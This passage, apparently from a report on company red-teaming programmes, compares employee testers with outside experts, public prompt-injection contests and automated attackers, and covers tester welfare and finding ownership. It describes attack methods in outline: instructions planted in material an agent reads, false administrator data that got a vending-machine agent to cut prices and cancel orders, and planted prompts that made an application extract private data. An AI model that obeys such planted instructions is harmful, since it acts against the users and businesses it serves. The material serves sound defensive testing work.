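Now suppose the company sends a second, equally convincing invoice, and nobody has learned anything from the first. It should again expect 40 approvals, but people who approved the first invoice would approve the second about 26 per cent of the time, compared with 6.4 per cent for everyone else. This gap comes entirely from differences between the people. Hydari and colleagues' records contain a similar gap, so the raw figures can't show whether clicking made people more careless.

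The difference also matters when an attacker keeps trying. If each run has an independent 8 per cent chance of approval, the assistant would approve at least one of five invoices about 34 per cent of the time. In this finance department, only about 25 per cent of employees would approve at least one of five, because many of the approvals would come from the same people. Employees might also remember the first invoice or hear about it from a colleague, which would change their chances of approving later ones.

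Further tries are independent only if the result of one doesn't change the next one's chance of success. When testing the assistant, the company must start a new session for each try and clear the assistant's memory and the mailbox. Otherwise, the assistant might find its earlier approval and take it as evidence that the supplier is genuine. If the test software saves the first answer and returns it 499 times, the company has made only one attempt.

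An 8 per cent rate is serious in both cases. A criminal who sends the invoice to the whole department needs only one person to approve it. When the company uses the assistant to process every invoice, the criminal can send another one if the first is rejected. Requiring a second person to confirm any new bank details would protect the company in both cases, as long as that person checks the original invoice instead of trusting the first approval.

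### Methods that carry over

Red-teamers can use a control group, as the phishing trials did. At UC San Diego Health, the choice of message affected the failure rate much more than training did, so comparing failure rates between two months could have been very misleading. A company can't send an employee the same message before and after training, because the person may recognise it, but it can randomly assign similar employees to training or no training and send both groups the same messages. Testing a repaired model is easier, because the company can run the same prompts on the old and new versions.

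*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reporting a phishing experiment like a clinical trial, with a diagram of how many people the researchers assessed, assigned, tested, followed up and analysed. Readers can then see whether a department dropped out of the results partway through. A staff red-teaming programme could publish a similar diagram for its prompts, from submission to final analysis. If only 50 of 600 submitted prompts were tested, the diagram would show how many the reviewers rejected as invalid and how many they left out for lack of space.

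Tests of models and tests of people also need to measure excessive caution. *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) examined 50,000 emails that employees of a bank with about 60,000 staff had reported as suspicious. Specialists found no threat in 34.8 per cent of them and classed 26.1 per cent as malicious. Most of the rest were simulated phishing emails or messages that employees were right to avoid. Reporting an email moves it to the bin, so a mistaken report can delay real work. The study also found signs that training and simulations led people to report more harmless emails.

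Reporting a genuine invoice as phishing is the human counterpart of a model's false refusal, so a phishing test should also include some genuine invoices and count how many the employees approve. Employees also need quick feedback, so that they can still pay a genuine invoice on time after reporting it.

Other methods for testing models don't work on people. A company can rerun a regression set on every new version of a model, but if it sent employees the same fake messages each month, it would mostly measure whether they remembered them. Testers can run one prompt a hundred times to find a rare fault in a model, but sending an employee a hundred fake invoices would probably annoy her and teach her to distrust her employer. Testers can also publish a model's failures under its name. Naming employees who clicked on a fake message could humiliate them and discourage others from reporting their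 own mistakes.

### When an assistant reads the mail

Some employees may no longer read every message themselves, because an AI agent can summarise an email, open its links or prepare a payment before they see it. An attacker can then target either the employee or the agent. A prompt injection may affect the agent even if the employee would see nothing unusual in the email. The agent may also leave out a detail that would have made the employee suspicious, such as an odd sender address.

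The company should test the agent and the employee together as well as separately. Suppose employees who read a fake invoice themselves approve it 8 per cent of the time. An agent now checks the mail first and flags the invoice as suspicious in 90 per cent of runs. Employees reject all the flagged invoices, but they trust the agent and approve 60 per cent of those it passes. The overall success rate falls to 6 per cent:

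10% × 60% = 6%

This apparent improvement disappears if an attacker finds a wording that the agent always passes, because the approval rate then rises to 60 per cent. In a department of 500 people who all use the same agent, that would mean about 300 approvals instead of the original 40. People who read their own mail are less likely to all miss the same sign of fraud. The company should therefore look for wordings that the agent consistently passes, then test how many employees notice the problem when they see only the agent's summary and how many do when they can also see the original message.

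Click records also become harder to interpret when an AI agent acts for an employee. Security software already opens links automatically to check them. Ho and colleagues removed clicks from Microsoft's network because its software had followed links in some of the test messages, and Rozema and Davis warn that automatic clicks can inflate the results. If an agent uses the employee's account, its clicks may be even harder to tell apart from the employee's. If the company gives the agent its own account, the records can show whether the employee or the agent opened a link or approved a payment.

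Without this distinction, the company might send the employee to a training course because her agent opened a link, which would waste her time without fixing the agent. If the agent opened the link without asking her, developers need to change its permissions or add a guardrail. If it showed her a clear warning and she approved the invoice anyway, the company should find out why she ignored the warning. If it gave her a misleading summary, the company needs to fix the summary before it can fairly judge her decision.

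## How being an employee affects the test and the tester

An employee who finds a fault in her company's assistant has to report it to the people who pay her and want to sell the assistant, so the fault may go unreported or be ignored. The testing can also harm the employee, particularly if she spends hours getting a model to produce disturbing material.

### The conflict of interest

An employee depends on her employer for her salary and promotions. If she finds a serious fault shortly before a launch, the company may have to delay, which costs money and embarrasses the manager who promised the date. If that manager has any say over her career, she may understate the fault, leave it out, or avoid testing the part of the product where she expects trouble. The manager then decides how seriously to take what she reports, and he has a similar reason to play it down.

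If employees find 20 serious faults and report 80 per cent of them, and managers accept 75 per cent of the reports, the company will work on only 12. The other eight are missing from the list of confirmed findings, so the programme appears to be working well. An employee whose manager ignores her report may also be unable to take it elsewhere. Gillespie and colleagues point out that confidentiality agreements and company norms can stop employees from raising concerns in public.

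Managers may also discount a report in good faith. In their review of earlier research, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that developers often prioritize technical reproducibility, while policy teams care more about regulation and reputation. A developer who isn't thinking about the launch date may still set aside a report because he can't reproduce it.

An employee's job also gives her advantages as a tester. A salesperson knows which discounts an assistant is allowed to offer, can test an unreleased version against confidential price lists, and may know the engineer who can correct a mistake. Permanent employees also usually have more job security than contractors, which might make it easier for them to report bad news.

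Employees do sometimes report awkward faults. Google's staff, for example, reported 28 problems with its voice assistant before launch. But interviews with red-teamers show that managers sometimes resist such reports, and no published study seems to have measured how often employees withhold them.

A company could run an experiment to test whether fear of the product manager keeps employees from reporting failures. It would tell a random half of its contributors that their reports will go to the product manager with their names attached, and the other half that their reports will go to an independent reviewer without names. Reviewers would then search the conversation logs for serious failures that contributors didn't report. Some contributors will have overlooked a failure, but this should be about equally common in both halves. If the first half left many more failures unreported, fear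 of the manager would be the likely reason.

### Seventeen practitioners in China

The most detailed evidence on pressure from managers comes from Ren and colleagues' 17 interviews with people in China. The interviewees were 19 to 35 years old, and two were women. Five were university researchers and two worked for outsourcing firms. Six worked inside technology companies according to the paper's text, but eight according to its table, probably because the text leaves out the two interviews used to refine the questions.

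None of the 17 had volunteered from an unrelated department. A group of three engineers who did red teaming alongside their usual work came closest to being a crowd of employee testers.

The researchers describe three ways organisations weaken red teaming, the first of which is resistance. Eleven interviewees said that testing began only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding could mean expensive changes. On the fifth day of one test, a red-teamer's boss hinted that he should let the blue team, the colleagues defending the system, win. Another red-teamer's group tested weather-prediction software by making it generate fake disaster reports. The leaders first thought the reports might work as social media promotion. But when the testers also managed to pause the system's weather sensors, the leaders became furious and ordered them to stop.

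Both of these red-teamers worked for outsourcing firms, so employees aren't the only testers who face this pressure. Contractors also depend on whoever is paying. One employee, an engineer who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up, described a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

Inertia is when testers find little because of habit or their closeness to the developers. One interviewee said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to attack it from that direction, which makes them less creative. Another recalled a manager who told testers to skip attacks already described online, because the engineers would have fixed those. If testers skip these attacks, nobody will know whether the engineers fixed them unless someone else checks.

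The researchers call doing just enough to avoid punishment "mediocracy". At one social media company, four people divided up a list of banned keywords and checked only whether the model used them. An interviewee from an e-commerce company said the company didn't want to be the least compliant in its industry but was happy to be "the second least".

These are one-sided accounts from a small group recruited through personal networks, so they can't show how common such pressure is. Some of the problems would probably affect a staff crowd too. If testing starts a week before launch, a serious finding will be unwelcome whether a specialist or an accountant reports it. Inertia should be less of a problem, since the accountant won't know how the developers trained the model.

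An employee from another department may also be safer, because her own manager has no stake in the launch. But she may struggle to be heard. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, and a volunteer from customer support could be in an even weaker position. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early in development, when changes are cheaper. Starting early would weaken the motive to resist, although the interviews can't show by how much.

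### When a manager asks for volunteers

An open call is officially voluntary, but it becomes hard to refuse when a manager forwards it with the words "I hope we'll all help." Gillespie and colleagues warn that employees may not be in a position to turn down a red-teaming request. Refusing is especially awkward when the material is unpleasant, because an employee may have to explain to her boss why she doesn't want to read about sexual violence.

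The organisers should therefore send the invitation themselves and let people choose or refuse topics without telling their managers. The manager's only part would be to approve a fixed number of hours for anyone who wants to join.

The hours employees spend testing need to replace other work. A salaried support agent receives the same pay whether or not she takes part. If she spends eight hours writing prompts and still has to close her usual number of customer requests that week, she has in effect done the testing unpaid. A salesperson who earns commission loses income while she tests, and prizes for a few winners won't make up for it, so the company should pay her for the time.

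Bias testing can put an unfair share of the work on minority staff even if nobody intends it. If a company has five Tamil speakers among its 500 employees and wants two of them in each of ten exercises a year, each speaker will get an average of four requests a year. Most of their colleagues may get none. Earlier research reviewed by Ren and colleagues found that companies often treat AI ethics work as a low-status chore for women and other underrepresented employees, and that it rarely helps their careers.

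In a more extreme example from the interviews, a woman at the e-commerce company said that managers had gradually moved all testing for AI-generated pornography to women because they believed that the work harmed men's health and that women were less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one employer, but it shows how women can end up with the worst material without any written policy.

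The STAR experiment gave little reason to have people write attacks about their own group, so a company can ask minority staff to help only with disputed responses and offer them extra pay or time off. Credit in performance reviews would also recognise the work, but staff would then find it harder to refuse.

### The effects of disturbing material

Content moderators mostly review harmful material that other people have made, but red-teamers have to get a model to produce such material. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this work interactional labour. To test for hate speech, for example, a red-teamer might learn a white supremacist's coded language, use it until the model writes something racist, record the result and start again.

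Pendse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which red-teamers reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury (distress from acting against one's own moral beliefs). They felt worse about themselves the better they were at the work. An interviewee in Ren and colleagues' study compared hours of labelling harmful content to taking part in a psychological experiment.

Knowing that the victim isn't real may not prevent stress. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she didn't exist, but the signs were weaker when they communicated with her only by text. The experiment measured short-term reactions, not lasting harm. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's early red-teaming exercise felt positive about their tasks, so a bad experience isn't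 inevitable.

More data is available on content moderators. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. About 24 per cent had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. In an earlier survey of a different group, 35 per cent had moderate to severe distress.

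Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less than monthly scored almost the same as the weekly and monthly group. This suggests that daily exposure is the main danger, but the survey asked about content that the moderators themselves found distressing. People who are already anxious may find more content distressing, which would produce the same pattern. The job also wasn't bad for everyone, as half of the 89 people who had moved to moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

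An employee who writes prompts for two afternoons has much less exposure than these moderators. The people who do triage may come closer, because they read the worst responses that all the contributors found. They would get no support from a programme that offers it only to contributors.

### Protections and how well they work

| Protection | What it means in a staff programme | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
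| Warnings, opt-outs and choice of topic | People know what they may see and can refuse or stop | Some organisers use them, but no trial shows their effect |
| Exposure limits and rotation | Nobody works on disturbing material every day | The moderator survey fits this advice, but doesn't test it |
| Debriefing | Testers discuss how it felt to play an attacker | Actors use it; nobody has tested it on red-teamers |
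| Blurred or grey images | Reviewers see less detail or no colour | Two experiments found no benefit for mood or anxiety |
| Resilience training | Staff regularly practise ways of coping | One study without a control group |
| Counselling | Staff can talk to a professional in confidence | Surveys of moderators with mixed results |

The best tests of altering images to protect the people who view them have been discouraging. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, asked 309 people to judge 32 images, most of them disturbing. A random third saw blurred images, a third saw grey ones and the rest saw the originals. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how often the images came back to mind. People who saw blurred images said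 they had put a lot of effort into imagining the hidden details, which may be why blurring didn't help.

In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and those who picked blurred or grey images did no better on mood or anxiety than those who picked the originals. Few of the participants were moderators and the first experiment took about 35 minutes, so the results don't rule out a benefit over months of work. In an earlier trial that Lewitzka and colleagues describe, working moderators reported more positive feelings after two weeks of grey images and fewer after two weeks of blurred ones. Neither format reduced their negative feelings.

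In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that offered them resilience sessions during paid working hours. Secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's trauma, didn't rise significantly over about a year. Burnout and resilience got slightly worse.

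The study had no untrained group for comparison, and the researchers work for TaskUs. Only 131 of the moderators completed the third survey. Their average stress score at the start was 20.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, while the figures for the full group imply about 21.8 for those who didn't complete it, so the missing moderators may have been under slightly more strain from the beginning. TaskUs also screens applicants for their ability to cope with the job, which a company can't easily do with employees who answer an open call.

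The evidence on counselling is just as hard to interpret. Moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who used their employer's wellbeing service had less secondary trauma than those who didn't, but not significantly less general distress. People may seek help because they are already distressed, which would hide a benefit. Moderators who worried about confidentiality did worse on every measure, so an outside counsellor who reports nothing to the employer seems better than one in the personnel department.

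Contributors may need help even if few of them use counselling. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes moderators who avoided counselling because they feared traumatising the counsellor or preferred to leave work at work. In another survey it covers, moderators who talked to colleagues reported less distress. This supports giving contributors a private place to talk to one another, particularly if they can't discuss the prompts at home.

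The simplest way to protect employees is to leave the worst material out of the open call. A company testing an expenses assistant has little reason to ask its accountants for prompts about graphic violence. If it does need to test for this, it can ask specialists who have agreed to such work and have support in place. For everyone else, it can list the possible topics before they sign up and let them stop at any time without giving a reason. Unlike in a phishing test, the organisers don't need to hide the subject to get a realistic result, because they are testing the model rather than the employees.

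### Rules of participation

The programme needs written rules before anyone submits a prompt. The first should name the permitted targets, with the exact product, version, test account and dates. Permission to attack the company's own assistant may not cover the supplier's model that it runs on or a partner's website that the assistant can open. The organisers should get the supplier's written consent, partly because the supplier might otherwise notice the attacks and suspend the company's account. If a contributor gets into another system by accident, she should stop, save the record and tell the organisers.

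The rules should also say which material contributors must not create or keep. An employer can't give permission to break the law. In many countries it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, even if a model generated them, so nobody should try to produce one to prove that a model can. A lawyer should check the legal limits in every country where contributors work. For other dangerous subjects, such as weapons, contributors can stop at the first sign that the model will help, without collecting complete instructions.

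Even when the organisers supply invented data, the assistant may reveal a colleague's actual salary to a contributor. The contributor should send the record to a reviewer through a restricted channel, and shouldn't ask for more examples or paste the figure into a chat with other testers. Confidentiality rules should explicitly allow her to talk to a doctor or counsellor about how the work affected her.

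Employees also need protection from discipline. Suppose a payroll clerk types a racist insult to test a chatbot, and the company's monitoring software sends the message to the personnel department. Without a record of the exercise, she could face an investigation for doing what the organisers had asked. A test account, a list of authorised sessions and a signed promise from the personnel department not to discipline testers would prevent this. The promise should cover honest mistakes made within the rules, but not the use of the exercise as an excuse to read colleagues' files.

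The same promise should say that managers won't punish anyone for a finding that delays a launch. Anonymity, which Salesforce offered, makes such punishment harder because managers don't know who made the finding. This protection is a better reason to offer anonymity than the hope that it will lead to more inventive attacks.

### An owner and a deadline for each finding

Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems that red teams find ever get fixed. The tester of the weather software found a flaw in the basic design that the defenders could not repair. A finding like this needs an owner who can change the design, spend money or withdraw the feature. If the organisers send it to "the AI team", everyone can assume that someone else is dealing with it.

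Suppose that on 1 March reviewers confirm the fault from the earlier example, in which the hiring assistant criticised a career break. They assign it to the head of the hiring product, who has until 15 March to repair it and have someone else retest it, or to restrict the feature until the repair is ready. She can dispute the severity rating but can't lower it herself, because she is also responsible for the launch. A senior person outside her team decides such disputes.

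Sometimes the company will decide to launch with a known fault. That may be reasonable for a clumsy answer that does little harm, but the person who accepts the risk should sign a short explanation with a date for reviewing the decision. Otherwise, a product manager can leave the fault in place by repeatedly postponing the deadline for fixing it.

The organisers should tell all staff every month how many findings are open, repaired, accepted and overdue, without naming contributors. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* argues that red teaming should examine the organisation that builds a model as well as the model. If most of the overdue findings belong to one product team, that team may have too few engineers or a manager who puts the launch first, and writing more prompts won't solve either problem.

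Each contributor should also learn what happened to her report and why. If the owner closed it as harmless and she disagrees, she should be able to bypass her manager and ask a reviewer outside the product team to repeat the test.

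## Staff compared with outside testers and automated attacks

A company that worries about pressure on its employees can have outsiders or software do the testing instead. But outsiders know less about the company, and someone still has to tell the software what counts as a failure.

### OpenAI's reasons for choosing testers

Ahmad and colleagues list timing, expertise and the sensitivity of intellectual property as considerations when choosing between internal and external testers. Internal teams suit early work and cases where legal problems prevent outsiders from taking part. OpenAI brings in outsiders to find new risks, test its safeguards, supply expertise and give an independent assessment, which reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. For example, testers of its DALL-E image generators got past the protection against sexual images by describing innocent things that look similar.

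The white paper also lists drawbacks. External testing takes a lot of time and money, and outsiders with early access may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. A new attack can also help criminals if word of it spreads.

These reasons come from OpenAI's experience, not from a test in which insiders and outsiders attacked the same model. They also concern dedicated internal teams. Employees from other departments have the same access to unreleased products, but they usually lack such a team's skill.

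### Which advantages of internal testing remain

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) lists four advantages that internal red teams have over outside attackers. Internal teams can send unlimited requests, inspect the model and its training data, use knowledge the company keeps secret, and fix faults before anyone exploits them.

The last advantage still holds for anyone who tests before launch, including employees. Unlimited requests now matter mainly for automated testing, because a person typing by hand rarely reaches a limit. Perez and colleagues also pointed out that a company can lift the limit for outsiders it has invited.

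Developers still benefit from access to their own models. For example, OpenAI's newest automated attacker often receives the probability that the target model assigned to each word of its answer. A company that rents a model from a supplier usually can't see these probabilities or the training data, but its employees do know its policies and customer records.

Secrecy probably gives the least protection, because attacks developed on one model often work on others. A speaker in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says 15 to 50 per cent of attacks transfer, depending on the model. An outsider can therefore practise on another model, but will still not know which discounts a salesperson may approve.

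According to Perez and colleagues, outside attackers also have three advantages. They need only one success, they may think of harms that the internal team didn't expect, and they can reuse attacks from other models. Employees from several departments could help the internal team anticipate harms it would otherwise miss, but Perez and colleagues didn't test this.

### Public competitions

Meta reported in 2023 that more than 350 internal and external testers had worked on its Llama 2 models. Public competitions have since become much larger. Gray Swan's Arena, which opened in September 2024, has a community of about 15,000 people, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). That figure counts participation in the Arena's Discord channel, so it overstates how many people take part in any one contest. In a competition in late 2025, the 464 participants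 in the final data produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026).

The Arena's largest contest began in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Entrants attempt indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in web pages or other material that an agent will read during its work. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Reflection AI model, Gray Swan built this kind of contest with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two government bodies, and had held six rounds by August 2026. The companies fund the prizes and use the contest to test their models, so it isn't completely independent of them.

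The public Arena offers only models with guardrails. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI developers, sometimes using models without them, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. A company can therefore get outside testing without releasing its product publicly, although the testers are less varied than an open crowd.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacks on agents require more technical skill than attacks on chatbots did, so fewer people are able and willing to make them. The same will probably be true among employees. But the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, so job titles are a poor predictor of who will do well.

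### People against software

The largest reported difference between people and software comes from OpenAI. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attack other models while those models learned to resist. They then gave it scenarios from the late-2025 Gray Swan competition, with the human attacks removed, and had it write new attacks against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that the model succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people.

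The two figures may not measure the same thing. OpenAI's announcement gives them as shares of scenarios, while the paper compares average attack success rates. People could beat every scenario at least once and still succeed in only 13 per cent of their attacks. Across the whole competition, which covered 13 models, 12.8 per cent of submissions succeeded. Because that rate covers so many models, its match with OpenAI's figure may be a coincidence, but it raises the possibility that the human rate is per attack.

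Practice on the target also made a big difference. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could try attacks on GPT-5.1 first. The human competitors could practise too, but they averaged only about four chats per submitted attack.

The people in this comparison were competition entrants, not employees. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may think of new scenarios or kinds of attack. The researchers judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by reading them and didn't count how many distinct failures the entrants and GPT-Red each found.

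An earlier study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges on a public training platform run by the company Dreadnode. Users who automated at least part of their work eventually solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked by hand.

Much of this difference could come from persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged eight. If every attempt in either group had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a session of eight attempts would succeed about 8 per cent of the time and a session of 472 about 99 per cent. Users also chose their own method, and those who could write the software may have been better attackers anyway. The researchers add that people are more likely to automate hard challenges,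 which makes the two groups harder to compare.

When people succeeded, they were faster than software, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes. This is partly because nobody needed to automate the easy challenges. One user got the hidden text on the 12th try by turning the request into a riddle, while an automated session on another challenge took 614 tries.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes two problems that even a carefully designed comparison would have to deal with. Open competitions attract many beginners, so the average entrant's results are a poor measure of what a skilled person can do. Software makes far more attempts than people do, so counting attempts until the first success makes it look inefficient even if it finishes sooner.

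### Success and coverage

Mulla and colleagues recorded 4,214 successful attempts, but each challenge had a set goal, such as extracting hidden text. The successes therefore cover at most 30 goals, whichever method people used. Neither this study nor the GPT-Red comparison shows whether software finds more kinds of failure than people do.

A high success rate can come from repeating one attack, as the sales manager did with her ten rewordings of the price leak. An automated attacker did the same when Perez and colleagues rewarded it for drawing offensive replies from an early chatbot. Its success rate rose above 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot often replied offensively when asked what it would do if nobody could see it. Without these rewards, the same kind of attacker succeeded only 3.7 per cent of the time but asked more varied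 questions.

Newer methods reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes rewarding an attacker for differing from its earlier attempts. GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against one model, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. But among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied. A high success rate therefore isn't a sign of either variety or narrowness, and variety has to be measured separately.

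Perez and colleagues came closest to comparing what people and software found. They listed the 100 phrases most likely to make the chatbot's replies offensive, and 37 of them didn't appear in an existing collection of conversations by paid human attackers. But the software produced half a million questions, while the human collection contained only 2,598 opening questions. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the people's discoveries the software missed. Of the people's questions, 36 per cent were openly offensive, compared with at most 19 per cent of the software's, which suggests that the two methods were testing different weaknesses.

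### The four sources side by side

The last column separates published evidence from argument. None of the evidence comes from a trial that compared all four sources.

| | Staff crowd | Outside experts | Public competition | Automated attacker | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Unreleased products and internal rules | Whatever the company grants | Usually a protected version | Whatever its operator grants | Ahmad and colleagues, Kahn and Wallace and colleagues; argument for staff |
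| Confidentiality | Existing employment contracts | Non-disclosure agreements | Hard to control outside private rounds | Few extra people, but a supplier may see the data | Mostly argument |
| Domain knowledge | The company's products and customers | A profession or region | Depends on who enters | Broad, but without unwritten company rules | Ahmad and colleagues for experts; otherwise argument |
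| Attack skill | Mixed | High if the company selects for it | From beginners to the best | High in recent tests | *The Attacker Moves Second* and Wallace and colleagues; argument for staff and experts |
| Variety | Many jobs, one employer | Few people, different fields | Many backgrounds, one set of prizes | May repeat one successful pattern | Perez and colleagues for software; otherwise argument |
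| Cost | Working hours | Fees and the organisers' time | Prizes and a platform | Computing, and training if needed | Ahmad and colleagues, Kahn and Wallace and colleagues; argument for staff |
| Independence | Low | Higher, unless they depend on repeat work | Higher, though developers may sponsor it | Depends on who runs it | Ahmad and colleagues for experts; otherwise argument |

The cost of testing by staff is easy to overlook because the company already pays their salaries. If 100 employees each spend eight hours testing and their time costs $60 an hour, the company has spent $48,000 before anyone starts triage. Automated attacks range from cheap to extremely expensive. Microsoft's testing software, PyRIT, is free, while training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the final training stage of one of OpenAI's recent main models.

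### Failures that only the company would recognise

Employees' submissions might seem unnecessary if software can already write better attacks. Good evidence for this comes from a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where an AI agent sets prices and takes orders. GPT-Red achieved all three goals that Wallace and colleagues gave it: it cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. Its attack on the real machine included false data that made a message seem to come from a trusted administrator.

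These were breaches of one business's rules, so software can find company-specific failures. But the software worked out how to break the rules only after people had chosen the three goals, described the system and supplied a simulation for practice.

Outsiders can do the same if someone writes the rules down. In an example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a contestant got an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records, which broke the scenario's privacy policy. The FAR.AI talk describes a month-long contest that produced about 60,000 violations of such policies, although many may have repeated the same fault.

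Unwritten rules are harder to test for. Suppose support staff at an energy company mark an account "R7" when the fraud team is investigating the customer. A customer asks why his refund is late, and the assistant replies that his account has an R7 note. A judge model would probably treat the code as harmless, but a support agent would recognize that the assistant had tipped off a suspect. An automated attacker might produce this conversation a hundred times without anyone noticing the failure. Once an agent reports it, software can search for other ways to make the assistant reveal the code.

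A company could give an automated attacker all its policies and have a language model suggest goals. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* reports that generating goals with a language model is easy for general harms. With this setup, employees would add only what the documents leave out or get wrong, which might be very little if the documents are thorough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automation let Microsoft's red team test far more attacks, but that people still had to set priorities, define new kinds of harm and plan attacks on whole systems. In one operation, testers used a less common language to learn the names of an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the application write a script, and ran the script to extract private data. The testers wrote these prompts by hand, but they were full-time specialists, so the operation is evidence for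 the value of human judgement but not for recruiting employees from unrelated jobs.

Employees' submissions therefore seem most useful for their goals and explanations, and least useful for their exact wording. A company could check this by giving its written policies to automated attack software and having the software and employees test the same version of the model. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each finding would group the findings by fault and count the faults that only one side had found. If employees found no serious faults that the software had missed, the company could stop asking them to write prompts.

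### A sensible order

It makes sense to begin with a dedicated team and automated tools, which can check that the test environment is safe and remove well-known weaknesses, so that 50 employees don't later report the same known jailbreak. Ahmad and colleagues likewise expect automation to free people for the most valuable work.

A company can invite staff to contribute mainly situations, rules and the consequences of breaking those rules. Someone in payroll could write, "The assistant must not reveal that a colleague's wages go to a creditor", even if she can't think of a way to make the assistant reveal it. Specialists or software can then write prompts that disguise the request, and repeat each promising attack.

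Microsoft combined people and software in a similar way when it tested an image generator for gender bias. Testers wrote prompts about scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving either person's gender. They used software to generate 50 images from each prompt, then labelled the people in the images by hand and interpreted the results.

Some evidence supports combining human and automated attacks. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), an automated system succeeded 75 per cent of the time with attack methods designed by people and 78 per cent with methods it had proposed. With both, it reached 82 per cent according to the paper's table, or 86 per cent according to its text. However, Dreadnode's users did worse when they mixed manual and automated sessions (63.1 per cent) than when they used only automated ones (76.9 per cent). Some may have switched methods because they were stuck, so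 this doesn't show that mixing made them less effective.

Outside experts should come next if the product needs knowledge that the staff lack, or if customers need an independent opinion. They should start without seeing the employees' findings. Besides avoiding the employees' assumptions, this lets the company estimate how many faults remain. Suppose employees find 12 faults, outsiders find ten, and five are on both lists. Together they have found 17. If the two searches were independent and every fault was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be:

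12 × 10 ÷ 5 = 24

About seven faults would then remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Some faults are much easier to find than others, so both groups will tend to find the same ones. The real total is therefore probably higher.

A public competition works best at the end of testing, with a protected version of the model and invented data. If the company held it first, it would pay outsiders for faults that its own staff could have found quickly.

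### When a staff crowd adds little

Employees add least when the target is a general model with no connection to their work. A hundred people in sales and finance are unlikely to improve a test of whether a model will help someone make biological weapons. Software can also write most of the attacks when the model must follow a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a program can check whether it broke that rule.

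Ordinary jailbreak attempts on a well-defended model may also be a poor use of employees' time. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the late-2025 competition on GPT-5.6, essentially none succeeded. GPT-Red, which could write new attacks, had a success rate below 4 per cent. Skilled people might also succeed with new attacks, but beginners who rely on familiar tricks probably won't, and would do better to look for wrong answers in their own field.

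A small company's employees may know little about the people who will use its product. If 12 engineers make a reading assistant for blind pensioners, paying a few of them to test it should reveal more than inviting all the engineers to test it. If nobody has time to check employees' reports or fix the problems they find, the company should wait before inviting them, because more reports would only add to the backlog.
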